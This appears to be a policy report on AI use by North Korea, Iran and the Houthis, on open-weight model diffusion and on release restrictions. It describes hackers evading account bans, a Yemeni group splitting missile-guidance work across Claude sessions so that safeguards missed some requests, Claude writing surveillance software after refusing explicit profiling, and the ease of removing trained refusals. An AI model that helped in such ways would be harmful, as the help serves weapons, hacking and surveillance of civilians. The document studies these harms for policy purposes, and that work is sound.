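The most advanced AI that North Korea uses is made by foreign companies, and its hackers and programmers use it under false names. The government earns money by placing thousands of programmers in remote jobs at foreign companies that do not know whom they have hired. 38 North reports that these workers use AI to write applications, to alter their faces and voices in video calls, and to answer technical questions during interviews. One of them interviewed with an AI company and, on the same day, received interest from about 20 other firms, all for jobs in AI development. Such jobs provide wages, training and a chance to steal an employer's technology. 38 North also cites reports that military intelligence has been setting up AI research units, including one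 called Research Center 227, near the universities that train hackers.

OpenAI said in February 2025 that it had banned accounts it linked to North Korean hackers and to fraudulent job applications. In August 2025, Anthropic disclosed that North Korean workers had been using Claude to get and keep programming jobs, and it banned the accounts it had found. Anthropic wrote that some of the workers seemed unable to write basic code or professional English without the model. If so, AI let them do skilled work that they could not do at all without it, which is a clearer case of uplift than anything in the Boston laboratory trial.

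A user whose account is banned may open another. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in North Korea, but state media published pictures in February 2025 of teaching material about it at Kim Il Sung University, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea seen using ChatGPT in AI education* (2025). Park Min-ju, a South Korean professor who studies the North, told a conference it was highly likely that the state lets trainee hackers and elite programmers use ChatGPT under supervision, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *North using generative AI to train hackers, conduct research, experts say* (2025).

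In August 2026 the South Korean security firm Genians reported that Kimsuky, a North Korean group best known for espionage, had set up its own servers to run language models and coding assistants offline. This would make bans irrelevant. Genians said the group was using the tools to automate attacks, sort stolen data and improve its deceptive emails. Reuters could not confirm the findings. The AI-written summary in the OECD's *North Korean Hacking Group Uses AI Tools to Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) names GPT-4 as one of the models. Nobody can download GPT-4, so either the group was still using some models over the internet or the summary is wrong. But running a language model offline takes no rare skill, and even without bans, a group that handles stolen secrets has good reason to keep them off an American company's computers.

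In October 2026 Microsoft reported that two other groups, which it calls Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet, had used an open-source AI tool made for security testing. It judged that a third, Jade Sleet, now uses AI throughout its daily work, from researching targets to correcting code, according to VOA's *북한 해킹조직, SI 활용 일상화…사이버 공격 고도화 우려*. Onyx Sleet also produced more than 100 bait documents for individual targets in August and September, dozens of them within minutes of each other. Microsoft thinks AI very likely wrote them, although an ordinary program that fills in a template could work at that speed.

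INSS has found no confirmed case in which AI carried out a North Korean attack by itself from the break-in to the theft. The hackers currently use AI to save labour. INSS estimates that the country's cyber force has about 8,400 people. If AI saved each of them a fifth of their working time, they could do the work of 10,500 people, whereas training another 2,100 hackers would take years.

### Limited AI and disproportionate damage

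North Korea stands at a different point on each of the three levels of AI, depending on whether one counts what it can make or what it can use:

| Level | What it can make | What it can use |
|---|---|---|
| Task-specific AI | Face, speech and object recognition, probably including simple target recognition for drones | The same, improved with foreign code |
| Dangerous general-purpose model | Nothing known | Any open-weight model that fits its chips, and hosted models until the owner closes the account |
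| Leading model | Nothing, and no visible means of training one | Hosted models, under false names and with the owner's safeguards in place |

Kim Sang-bae writes that North Korea lacks the chips, data and electricity to develop the best AI models, but he thinks this is less reassuring than South Korea hopes. He argues that AI is a general-purpose technology, so even a limited version can do great damage once a state builds it into weapons and organisations that already work. North Korea has thousands of trained hackers, a large stock of missiles and a nuclear arsenal, so it does not need an outstanding model to become more dangerous.

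He is most convincing about hacking, where North Korea's organisation is excellent and the AI can come from abroad. Even there, it is hard to say how much of the damage is due to AI. He cites the theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance as an example of North Korea's power, but 38 North points out that its hackers were already succeeding without relying heavily on AI. The army's gain from AI is real but smaller. Drones that find their own targets would kill more soldiers in a war, but artillery within range of Seoul can already kill very large numbers of civilians.

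Neither kind of damage is the catastrophe in the argument's fourth premise. North Korea's hackers mainly steal money and secrets, and a government that funds itself partly with stolen cryptocurrency has some reason to want the financial system to keep working. No public evidence connects its AI work to engineered diseases, but this is weak reassurance because a biologist who questioned a downloaded model would leave no trace for Microsoft or Genians to find.

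Kim Sang-bae's worst case is that North Korea uses its nuclear weapons, and this risk depends more on South Korea's AI than on the North's. South Korea plans to find and destroy the North's missiles before they launch if an attack seems imminent, and AI could help it find them faster. He fears that Kim Jong Un might then believe he was about to lose his arsenal, and use it first. The weakness of North Korea's own systems would add to the danger, since a government that cannot see clearly what its enemy is doing has more reason to assume the worst. 38 North also expects the country to experiment with AI in the command of its strategic forces. If it does, its engineers will be relying on foreign models, in a political system where few people dare to report a fault.

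## AI in Iran and among the Houthis

Iran should find it much easier than North Korea does to acquire AI. It has more than three times as many people, large engineering universities, a private technology industry and neighbours that trade with it despite American sanctions. In 2026 it put down mass protests and then fought the United States and Israel with whatever AI it had. Their air strikes killed its supreme leader and damaged its AI laboratories. The Houthis, whom Iran supports, are a test case for what an armed movement with its own territory can do with AI.

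### A national programme short of machines

Ali Khamenei, the supreme leader who died in the war, ordered a national AI effort in 2021. The strategy that followed was meant to expand research at home, reduce dependence on foreigners and make Iran a leading technological power in its region, according to *AI Has Enhanced Iran’s Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict*, a July 2026 study by Recorded Future, an American company that tracks cyber threats. Sanctions and a weak economy have held the programme back.

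The best-known Iranian computer for this work is Simorgh, a supercomputer that Amirkabir University in Tehran unveiled in the same year. Its rated speed is 0.56 petaflops, or 5.6 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second. Simorgh would take nearly five years to train the modest chatbot that would take more than fifty years on North Korea's four old graphics cards. This estimate is rough because engineers rate supercomputers on very precise arithmetic, while AI training can use faster, less precise arithmetic. But a single Nvidia H100, a chip announced in 2022, can do the less precise kind at almost twice Simorgh's rated speed. Companies and the armed forces may own better machines that nobody has announced.

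Iranian buyers can get modern chips on the grey market, but middlemen charge extra for the risk, and the fall of the rial adds to the cost because sellers want dollars. A laboratory that needs eight chips can absorb the higher cost, but a company that wants thousands also has to find someone able to smuggle that many.

Iran has some of the world's largest gas reserves, yet in recent summers the authorities have cut power to homes and factories because supply could not meet demand. Ten thousand modern AI chips would add little more than ten megawatts to national demand, which peaks at more than 70,000. The government could keep a military data centre running if it wanted to, so the shortages mainly hurt private companies and universities.

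The state has created other obstacles. In January 2026, during the protests, it began an internet blackout that lasted 88 days, according to Recorded Future. Ordinary programmers lost access to the foreign code, research papers and chatbots that much of their work depends on, while the state's hackers kept working.

Iranian researchers published 631 AI conference papers in 2010 and only 245 in 2014. The Tehran Times' *National AI platform to be redeveloped* attributes the fall mainly to sanctions, smaller research budgets and changes in science policy, which puts part of the blame on the government even though the newspaper is close to it. The number recovered to 488 by 2017, while sanctions were eased under the 2015 nuclear agreement, and was 355 in 2023. Iran's share of the world's AI conference papers fell from 1.9 percent to 0.5 percent over roughly the same period, even though it published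 more papers in 2023 than in 2014, because other countries' output grew much faster. Turkey replaced Iran as the region's leader.

Iranian programmers have done better with open-source software, which they can write without a laboratory or a conference visa. The same article counts 2,728 Iranian open-source AI projects in 2023, up from almost none in 2010. It puts Iran's share of such projects worldwide at 1.1 percent, up from 0.3 percent a year earlier. That one-year jump looks more like a change in counting method than a surge in programming, but the growth since 2010 is probably real.

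In 2025 Iran began testing a national AI platform that can keep working when the country cuts itself off from the global internet. The Financial Times' *How Iran’s military harnesses ChatGPT* reports that the platform was developed by Sharif University of Technology in Tehran, which is under Western sanctions for its military ties. Analysts told the newspaper that Iran has built much of its AI on open-source and locally designed models, which it runs on closed networks. These could include military systems unknown to outsiders. No public evidence shows that Iran has trained a leading model, and it could not train one with hardware like Simorgh.

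### AI in the war of 2026

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026, and a fragile ceasefire followed in early April. Recorded Future's analysts reviewed security firms' findings, social media, Iranian state messaging and activists' investigations for the first half of 2026. They concluded that AI had made Iran faster and more productive at what it already did, without changing how it fights. The evidence is good for hacking, propaganda and surveillance but poor for weapons.

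AI companies and security firms have repeatedly caught Iranian hackers using foreign models. Google found that APT42, a state-backed group, had given its Gemini model a target's biography and asked for a persona that would get the target talking. Such help is useful to the hackers because, as a security analyst told the Financial Times, it is hard for someone in Tehran to chat for a month as a personnel manager living in California. A group with probable links to Iran's intelligence ministry also used ChatGPT to improve a script for deleting databases, and used the script in April against an American vehicle-tracking company.

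Some of the other evidence is circumstantial. Researchers at the security firm Group-IB found emojis in the code comments of one Iranian program, where chatbots often put them and human programmers seldom do. Another firm, HarfangLab, found traces of AI in malicious files disguised as lists of dead protesters, and thought the hackers had assembled their tools badly because they didn't fully understand them. Google has found that Iranian hackers use its chatbot much more than North Korean, Russian or Chinese hackers, who are more skilled, so heavy use of AI may be a sign that a group lacks skill.

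The United Arab Emirates said it was facing more than half a million cyberattacks a day, with ChatGPT assisting the attackers. Totals this large usually include every automated probe of a network, and the figure does not show how many attacks involved AI. OpenAI said that Iranian users mostly asked for research, translation and help with code, and that its models with safeguards offered no new hacking abilities. OpenAI has an interest in saying this, but Recorded Future reached a similar view.

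Attacks on industrial machinery are the kind of hacking that comes closest to the catastrophes feared from AI. In 2024 OpenAI reported that CyberAv3ngers, a group linked to Iran, had used ChatGPT to research the small computers that control such machinery. The security firm CloudSEK later repeated the research with an AI agent and found another exposed control system in the United States. CloudSEK said an attacker could get a list of reachable American devices with known default passwords in under five minutes. In May 2026 another Iranian group sabotaged an industrial refrigeration system in Israel by programming it to fail. The attack required knowledge of both Windows software and refrigerants, but there is no direct evidence that AI supplied either.

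AI has helped Iran most with propaganda. A group whose customers include the Iranian government made cartoons in which Lego figures of President Trump and other leaders are mocked or punished, and it could produce a two-minute video in about a day. Iranian diplomats also posted AI-made jokes and memes, and their accounts drew nearly a billion views in 50 days, though that doesn't mean they changed anyone's mind. Other videos were false, such as one of an American aircraft carrier on fire. The many fakes also hurt Iran by leading people to dismiss genuine photographs of pro-government crowds as AI-made.

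Iran's AI surveillance has mostly targeted Iranians. Organisations linked to the country's security services have had FindFace, a Russian face-recognition system, since 2019, according to leaked company records published by the journalists' network Forbidden Stories. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers abuses the company found between December 2025 and August 2026, describes two units tied to Iranian security agencies that used 16 Claude accounts. One built a browser extension, disguised as a guide to prayer times, that collected the identities of social media users. The other claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in a year. Claude refused explicit requests to profile people, but Anthropic's safeguards let through many requests to write software for doing so.

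The claims about weapons are much weaker. Before the war, commanders of the Revolutionary Guards, the military force that answers to the supreme leader, said that AI guided several of their missiles, drones and unmanned boats. The Guards did not mention AI when they announced missile salvoes during the war. This may be because Alireza Tangsiri, the naval commander who had made most of the claims about missiles, died in an Israeli strike on 26 March, or because the claims were exaggerated. Between the start of the war and 1 June, no published examination of a downed Iranian drone reported AI components.

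Iran may have received AI guidance equipment for drones from Russia. In June 2025 Ukrainian specialists took apart a Russian drone of Iranian design and found an Nvidia computer module and a thermal camera, which let the drone recognise a target and steer towards it without satellite navigation. Russia reportedly sent Iran drone hardware and tactical advice during the 2026 war. The hardware may have included similar equipment, but nobody has confirmed this.

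Nicole Grajewski, who studies the Iranian military at Sciences Po in Paris, told the Financial Times that the consistent choice of targets in Iran's first salvoes might mean that planners had used rudimentary AI. It might equally mean that human planners had drawn up a good list in advance. The newspaper reviewed about 300 articles from Iranian military journals and found studies of AI for drone guidance, underwater targeting and faster decisions in command centres. These show what officers want, and an idea in a journal can take many years to reach a weapon.

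Iran did the most damage with methods it had used or planned for decades, such as massed missiles and drones and attacks on shipping in the Strait of Hormuz. That is hard to reconcile with the claim by Hendrycks and colleagues that pariah states are "less predictable". The leadership was fighting for its survival and had little reason to save its best weapons, so either it had no AI capable of mass destruction or it judged that using it would provoke worse retaliation. The first explanation is enough, so the war is weak evidence of what Iran would do with a more dangerous model.

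### What the air strikes achieved

The strikes of early April severely damaged the data centre that hosts the core of the national AI platform, along with laboratories at Sharif that worked on AI. University officials said the attackers had targeted AI research and scientific progress. Independent verification of the damage was limited when CW Pakistan's *Iran University Claims US Israel Attack Targeted AI Research And Scientific Progress* (2026) reported the claim on 8 April. The motive is even less certain, because Sharif's ties to the military gave the attackers other reasons to bomb it.

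In June the Iranian vice-president's office for science and technology announced that it would redevelop the platform "over the next few days". It said that the core and the software had survived, and that private companies would help restore the computing capacity. This was only a plan, and a government that had just been bombed had good reason to sound confident. But even if the work took six months longer than promised, the delay would be much shorter than the two to five years that Henry Rowen hoped in 1964 to gain from a raid on China's nuclear plants.

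How much the strikes could achieve depended on which part of Iran's AI they hit:

| Part of Iran's AI | Effect of the strikes | How Iran can recover |
|---|---|---|
| National platform's data centre | Severe damage | Use private companies' servers and buy new chips through middlemen |
| Sharif's AI laboratories | Severe damage | Move the work to other universities and replace equipment despite sanctions |
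| The platform's core and software | Survived, according to officials | Restore or copy them |
| Models on closed networks | Unknown | Install another copy elsewhere |
| Accounts with foreign AI companies | None | Open new ones when the companies close the old |

The strikes worked best against hardware, which a marginalised state finds hardest to replace. Bombing a data centre does not stop a hacker with a laptop and a ChatGPT account. Iran had no known cluster of thousands of chips to lose. If it had had one, the strikes might have set it back by years, because sanctions would have forced it to smuggle in every replacement chip.

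The strikes may also have made future strikes harder. Iranian officials said they wanted a more resilient platform, which presumably means spreading it over more sites. The April strikes were a small part of a war already under way, so they do not show whether a government would start a war to destroy an AI project, or whether the threat of war would make Iran abandon one.

Iran attacked data centres too. In early March, Amazon said that drones had hit two of its sites in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged a third in Bahrain. The Revolutionary Guards and the joint military headquarters also threatened Western technology companies and AI data centres in the Gulf. The Gulf states are building very large AI data centres within range of Iranian drones, while Iran has few of its own, so an exchange of such attacks would harm Iran less than its neighbours. Iran can therefore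 threaten data centres, as Hendrycks and colleagues expect great powers to do, with cheap drones and without an advanced AI programme.

### A Chinese satellite and sixteen chips

Iran got help from China that bombing Tehran could not interrupt. The Revolutionary Guards bought the satellite TEE-01B from the Chinese company Chang Guang after the satellite was launched in September 2024. In March 2026 they reportedly used it to gather intelligence for strikes on American bases in Saudi Arabia and Jordan. This account comes from Tom's Hardware's *Chinese satellite firm used 16 Nvidia A800 GPUs to train military-spotting AI*, which draws on CNBC's reporting and on Iranian military documents obtained by the Financial Times. In May the American government imposed sanctions on Chang Guang for supplying the Guards with satellite images of US forces.

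Chang Guang also trained an AI model, CGEarthEye, to classify scenes in satellite images, find and outline objects, and detect changes between images. Military image analysts do the same tasks, which also have many civilian uses. According to a July 2025 research paper, the company trained the model on 16 Nvidia A800 chips. Nvidia made the A800 for the Chinese market to comply with American export limits, which Washington tightened in 2023.

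There is no published evidence that Iran received the model or that the satellite carried any AI. CGEarthEye runs on computers on the ground, and Chang Guang could sell a satellite without it. Tom's Hardware says that buyers of Chinese satellites may also get access to image analysis, in which case Iran could have received the results without having the model. Another Chinese company, MizarVision, publishes satellite images in which AI has labelled military equipment. Australia's public broadcaster reported that the images may have helped the Guards find American and allied sites in the Gulf.

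The most important fact in this case may be that the model used only sixteen A800 chips, which fit in two ordinary servers and which a smuggler could move in a few crates. At their rated speed for AI arithmetic, they perform about 5 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, roughly nine times Simorgh's official rating. Export controls that aim to stop a country from training a leading model will do little to prevent task-specific AI of this kind. Iran could not, however, easily have obtained the many images from Chang Guang's own satellites on which the company trained the model.

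### Claude, the warships and the rockets in Yemen

Tom's Hardware's *Iran and Houthi rebels used Anthropic's Claude AI to target US warships* (September 2026) attributes the work on warships to a user linked to Iran, although its headline also implicates the Houthis. The site's later article on the satellite states that the Houthis used Claude to target American warships. Anthropic's investigators, however, found two separate cases, and only the Iranian one involved ships.

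Someone linked to Iran used Claude to compile targeting handbooks on American naval forces in the region. The handbooks drew on public material, including the identifiers that ships and aircraft broadcast, the names of American personnel from photograph captions, and known security flaws in ships' communications equipment. Claude also helped write software for searching commercial satellite images. Anthropic banned the account and passed what it knew to government authorities. It did not report that anyone had used the handbooks in an attack.

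Anthropic found a group in northern Yemen developing a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with a planned range of more than 2,000 kilometres, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic glider. The group used Claude to write the software that steers and stabilises a weapon in flight. It adapted an open-source autopilot to a flight computer built from the sort of hardware found in a phone, adjusted the controls and ran simulated flights. It used separate copies of Claude to write code, do research and check the code. The group hid its purpose by splitting the work into many sessions, and Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of its requests but not all.

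The group then test-fired a guided rocket. The test seems to have failed, because within hours the users came back to ask Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that they fielded a working weapon.

Anthropic did not name the Houthis. The news agency AP noted that they control the mountainous north, and it is hard to imagine anyone running three missile programmes there without their consent. The users could still have been Iranian advisers rather than Houthi engineers. Hazam al-Assad, a member of the Houthis' political bureau, told AP it was "unreasonable and illogical" to think that the group would rely on open sources to develop weapons. No one has independently confirmed Anthropic's findings. The company benefits from appearing vigilant, but its account is more believable because it also admitted that its safeguards had failed to stop a missile programme.

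How much Claude helped is harder to judge. Trevor Ball, a weapons analyst at Armament Research Services, told AP that the Houthis are nowhere near able to build hypersonic missiles, regardless of what they ask a chatbot. He also said that they already have Iranian anti-ship missiles that can correct their course, and are probably trying to depend less on Iranian shipments. Reducing that dependence would matter even if their own weapons were worse, because navies have seized many Iranian weapons on their way to Yemen but cannot intercept software that the Houthis write at home. The Houthis would still have to make or import engines, explosives and sensors.

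Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) describes tests in which models wrote guidance software to fly a simulated drone into a vehicle from 300 to 450 metres away. With code by Claude Opus 5, the drone hit a parked, brightly coloured car in 80 percent of launches and a moving one in 47 percent. The rate fell to 8 percent when the vehicle was a drab colour, and no model's code could reliably hit one that was camouflaged or trying to escape. With code by Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, the drone hit the parked car in 15 percent of launches. A group that lost access to the best hosted models and switched to K3 would therefore get much worse code, at least for this task. Flying a drone in a simulation is also very different from launching a rocket, where vibration, heat and badly made parts can cause a failure even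 when the software is good.

Anthropic banned the accounts in Yemen, but by then the users had already used Claude to program a set of simulation tools. The tools run offline and do not need Claude, so the users can keep using them despite the ban.

In October 2026, missiles hit Riyadh airport, killing 14 people and injuring more than 300. The Polish broadcaster RMF24, relaying the Daily Mail, reports in *Atakowali w sandałach, dziś używają AI. Sztuczna inteligencja pomogła im stworzyć rakiety* that the range and accuracy of the Houthi attack shocked the Saudis, and that the Houthis learned from Claude how to build long-range missiles that correct their own course. The claim about Claude goes well beyond what Anthropic found. It is unclear whether Claude had any part in the attack, and the guided missiles that the Houthis already had from Iran are a simpler explanation.

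## Open-weight models: what can be had by downloading

Anthropic could ban the accounts in Yemen, but no company can revoke access to a model that someone has downloaded. The North Korean hacking group Kimsuky reportedly already runs models on its own servers. The benefit of downloading a model to a sanctioned government or an armed movement depends on the chips it owns and on how far open-weight models trail closed ones.

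### Eight chips for Kimi K3.1 Pro

In early December 2026 the most capable open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, made by the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Moonshot published the model's weights on 4 November, twelve days after it began selling access. Moonshot describes it as an upgrade of Kimi K3, published in July, and says it spent much more computation on the later stages of training, according to The Tribune's *Chinas Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Both models have about 2.8 trillion weights.

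Only a small part of the model is active at any moment. Its designers divided most of it into 896 "experts", and it uses 16 of them for each token, as vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) explains. That comes to about 104 billion weights, or 3.7 percent of the total. Featherless, a company that hosts open models, points out that this saves computation but not memory. Any of the experts may be needed for the next token, so the operator has to keep all of them loaded.

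Moonshot stores most of K3's weights at about half a byte each, so the files take up about 1.56 terabytes. They fit on a portable disk and take about a day and a half to download at 100 megabits a second. Finding a computer with enough memory is harder. Eight Nvidia B300 chips have 2.3 terabytes of memory in total, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists a Dell server with B300s as compatible. Eight of AMD's MI355X chips can also hold the model.

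Older chips have less memory, so the operator needs more of them. The weights alone would fill twenty Nvidia H100s. The sixteen A800s that Chang Guang used to train its satellite model together hold at most 1.28 terabytes, which is too little for the weights. The four Titan XP cards in the North Korean research paper could hold about 3 percent of them.

An eight-chip B300 server costs very roughly half a million dollars on the open market, and a sanctioned buyer would pay smugglers much more. It draws about 15 kilowatts, which a diesel generator can supply. A government or a rich militia could easily afford one, but would also need people who can keep it running. An actor without a server can rent the same model from a company that hosts it, but then risks being banned.

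### Why running is so much cheaper than training

Running a model takes about two operations per active weight for each token, a third of what training takes, because the computer makes a prediction but doesn't adjust the weights. The number of tokens makes a bigger difference. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train Kimi K2.5, an earlier model with 32 billion active weights. Producing one token with K2.5 takes 2 × (32 × 10<sup>9</sup>), or 6.4 × 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP, so training it took as much computation as producing 90 trillion tokens. A server that produced 1,000 tokens a second would take nearly 3,000 years to produce that many. People who download the model don't have to pay for its training, because Moonshot already has.

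The number of chips still limits how much work the model can do. A server with one set of weights can handle many conversations at once, because each time it reads the weights from memory it can use them for every conversation. A server with eight B300s could in theory read all of K3's weights about 41 times a second. If it manages half that in practice while handling 50 conversations, each conversation gets about 20 tokens, or 15 words, a second. Eight such servers, costing about $4 million, would handle 400 conversations. By the same rough estimate, a company with 100,000 of these chips could handle more than 600,000.

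An attacker can use each conversation with a model as a separate attempt to break into something, and may need only one success. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British and American government institutes that test AI models, reports that Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps of an attack on a simulated company network in one attempt out of ten. At that rate, ten independent attempts would have a 65 percent chance of at least one success, and 22 would have a 90 percent chance. Attempts on one real network would not be independent, since copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes and a failed attack may alert the defenders. But an attacker with hundreds of copies can try hundreds of networks. Export controls on chips therefore still do some good after a model's weights are public, because they limit the number of copies an attacker can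 run.

### How far behind the open models are

Recent estimates of the lag between open and closed models run from three months to seven:

| Source | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months, or 6 by a stricter standard |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Understanding photographs of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
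| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | About 3 months |

Epoch's figure for May comes from an index that combines the results of many tests. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open model and found the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. It used a lenient standard, counting an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of recalculations from resampled test results. Requiring the open model's actual score to be higher raises the average lag from four months to six. Epoch says the true lag may be longer still, because open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, probably as a result of their developers tuning them to the public ones, and because the leading companies do not always release their best models.

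*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest figure, using a different index of general ability. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached Kimi K3.1 Pro's score 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights, so the gap was 64 days at release and 93 days by 3 December. The gap grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model, so any single figure depends partly on the date. The open models that Raschka lists were between 64 and 175 days behind when they came out.

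In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which helped test Kimi K3, measured only hacking ability. The best open model was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, it did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On long simulated attacks, it matched one released almost seven months earlier, though AISI treats this as weaker evidence because there were fewer simulations than short tasks. AISI had previously found that open models released between January and September 2025 were six to ten months behind closed ones.

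AISI warns that these results do not support conclusions about other abilities or predict whether open models will repeat the jump in hacking ability that the closed models Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. The joint test of Kimi K3 soon indicated that an open model can be close to the leaders in general and much further behind in one dangerous skill. On Raschka's index K3 was only 95 days behind at its release, but in the simulated attack it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models. Those models took full control of the target software in 20 of 41 exploit-writing tasks on average, while K3 never did. In October Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in hacking at six to seven months.

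Moonshot has widened that gap on purpose. According to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the company removed cybersecurity data from K3.1 Pro's training and says the published model solves 81 percent of the problems on a difficult hacking test, compared with 90.5 percent for an unrestricted version. By the company's own figures, the published model kept most of the skill.

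At least for hacking, a dangerous general-purpose model is already available to download, even if it is some months behind the leaders. The two institutes concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone has given it a way in, although they tested it on a simulated network with no active defenders. Epoch reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes. It did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each.

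There seems to be no published estimate of the lag for biological weapons, but Epoch's general scores give some cause for concern. Anthropic tightened its safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because the model might help with such weapons. Opus 4 scores 143, while Kimi K2.5, which anyone has been able to download since January 2026, scores 148. The margins of error overlap, and a general score does not measure knowledge of biology, so this does not prove that K2.5 is as useful to a weapon-maker. But stricter safeguards on one company's model protect much less if a similar model is available without them.

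These lags apply to an actor that can run the largest models. One that has only gaming cards must wait for a smaller model with the same abilities. In August 2025 Epoch found that the wait was a year or less. Stored at half a byte per weight, a model with 27 billion weights takes up about 14 gigabytes, which fits on one good gaming card or two of the North Koreans' Titan XPs.

### Why safeguards do not bind the holder

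Once a model's weights are public, its developer has to rely on safeguards such as trained refusals, which AISI notes are often easy to undo. Even with its safeguards intact, DeepSeek V4 Pro refused AISI's hacking tasks only occasionally, and the refusals did not stop the testers. Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting attacks.

Removing dangerous material from the training data is a more thorough safeguard than teaching a model to refuse, because the model never properly learns the material. However, a determined user can train the model further, and Moonshot's results suggest that a capable model can work out much of what its developers left out. Licences offer even less protection. Moonshot requires a separate agreement from any company that sells access to K3.1 Pro and takes in more than $20 million a year, but a government that already ignores sanctions has little reason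 to respect a licence.

### Why a fixed ability gets cheaper

The cost of training a model to a given level of ability falls for two reasons. Chips improve, so a dollar buys more operations each year. Engineers also find better designs, data and training methods, so reaching the same level takes fewer operations. Researchers call this second improvement algorithmic efficiency, and they disagree widely about its speed.

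*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, gives the lowest of the main estimates. Based on how well models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text, it found that the computation needed for a given result halved roughly every eight months, which is about a threefold fall each year. Later work at Epoch, based on scores across many tests, put the rate at about sixfold a year. Aaron Scher, co-author of *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, got between 16-fold and 60-fold a year by looking at how little computation later developers had needed to match an existing score.

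The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Measures of text prediction capture little of what developers gain from the final stages of training. Scher's measure includes those gains, as well as gains from training on the answers of better models, which the first developer to reach a given level could not do. It may also count tuning to public tests as progress. His range is the least certain of the three estimates, but it best fits the position of a marginalised state, which would be following others and could copy from them.

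The choice of estimate makes a large difference to a country that wants to build its own model. With the methods used for Kimi K2.5, Iran's Simorgh supercomputer would take about 330 years to train an equivalent. The last column shows how long Iran would have to wait before Simorgh could do it in one year:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Gain after two years | Iran's wait |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 9 times | 5.3 years |
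| 6 times | 36 times | 3.2 years |
| 16 times | 256 times | 2.1 years |
| 60 times | 3,600 times | 1.4 years |

This generously assumes that the gains continue and that Iranian engineers learn of each one at once. A country that can download K2.5 doesn't need to wait.

### Wider access and a moving frontier

Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown argue in a 2023 paper, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, that greater efficiency does not let small countries catch up. They write that it has an access effect, because more actors can afford to train a model of a given ability, and a performance effect, because everyone gets a better model for the same money. The developers with the most chips benefit too, so they can reach new abilities first and stay ahead while older abilities spread.

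Suppose that a small country can afford 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, a large company can afford 10<sup>27</sup>, and training a model with some dangerous ability takes 10<sup>25</sup>. If efficiency triples each year, the country can train such a model after a little over four years. By then the company's 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP achieve what would have taken 10<sup>29</sup> at the start, so it is still ahead by a factor of 10,000, or more if it has also bought more chips.

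In their view, this gives the world some warning, because dangerous abilities should appear first at a few large developers, which can test for them, tell governments and help build defences before the abilities spread. They do not think this makes the spread safe, because a lead offers less protection if extra ability stops making much difference, or if attacking is so much easier than defending that a better model cannot stop a worse one. A company whose AI is far better than a terrorist's still cannot protect a city from a virus unless somebody has used that AI to develop vaccines, filters or early detection.

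Publishing a model's weights shortens the warning time. The small country in the example waits four years only if it trains its own model. If a large developer publishes the weights of a model with the dangerous ability, the country waits only as long as that developer lags behind the leaders, which has recently been a matter of months.

### Restrict releases or prepare for them

Hendrycks and colleagues, among others, would restrict releases mainly because nobody can undo one. Few companies can train models near the frontier, so a rule on releases would need to cover only those few. It could also be narrow, like the proposed ban on releasing models with expert skill in virology, and allow other releases.

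Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think this approach will fail. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and the cost keeps falling, so keeping such models from everyone who might misuse them would take an implausible degree of global control. They think trying could also make societies more fragile, because a flaw in one model affects everyone who depends on it if a few companies hold all the capable ones, and a society that relies on denying access is badly prepared when denial fails. They would put the effort into resilience instead, by strengthening the defences an attacker has to get past whatever tools he uses. For example, software companies can use AI to find and repair flaws before attackers find them, and firms that make DNA to order can screen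 their customers. Some of this work requires good models, and defenders can run open ones privately and adapt them.

The best argument for restricting open models is that even a temporary delay can be useful. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as a window in which defenders can prepare. A ban on publication could still gain time as costs fall. If costs fall by a factor of three each year, a ban could hold back a country with a computer like Simorgh for five years, provided it could not copy a model by some other route. If they fall by a factor of sixty, the same ban would gain 17 months, which is too short to rebuild a waterworks' control system but perhaps long enough to stockpile masks.

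Narayanan and Kapoor have a strong answer on enforcement. By Raschka's measure, the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, is about three months further behind than Kimi K3.1 Pro. An American ban on releases would therefore not lengthen the lag while Chinese companies kept publishing, and a Chinese ban alone would lengthen it from about three months to six. Only a joint ban could lengthen it much further. Rivals can agree on such things, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with the Non-Proliferation Treaty during the Cold War, but neither had companies that had built their reputations by giving the technology away, as open-model developers have.

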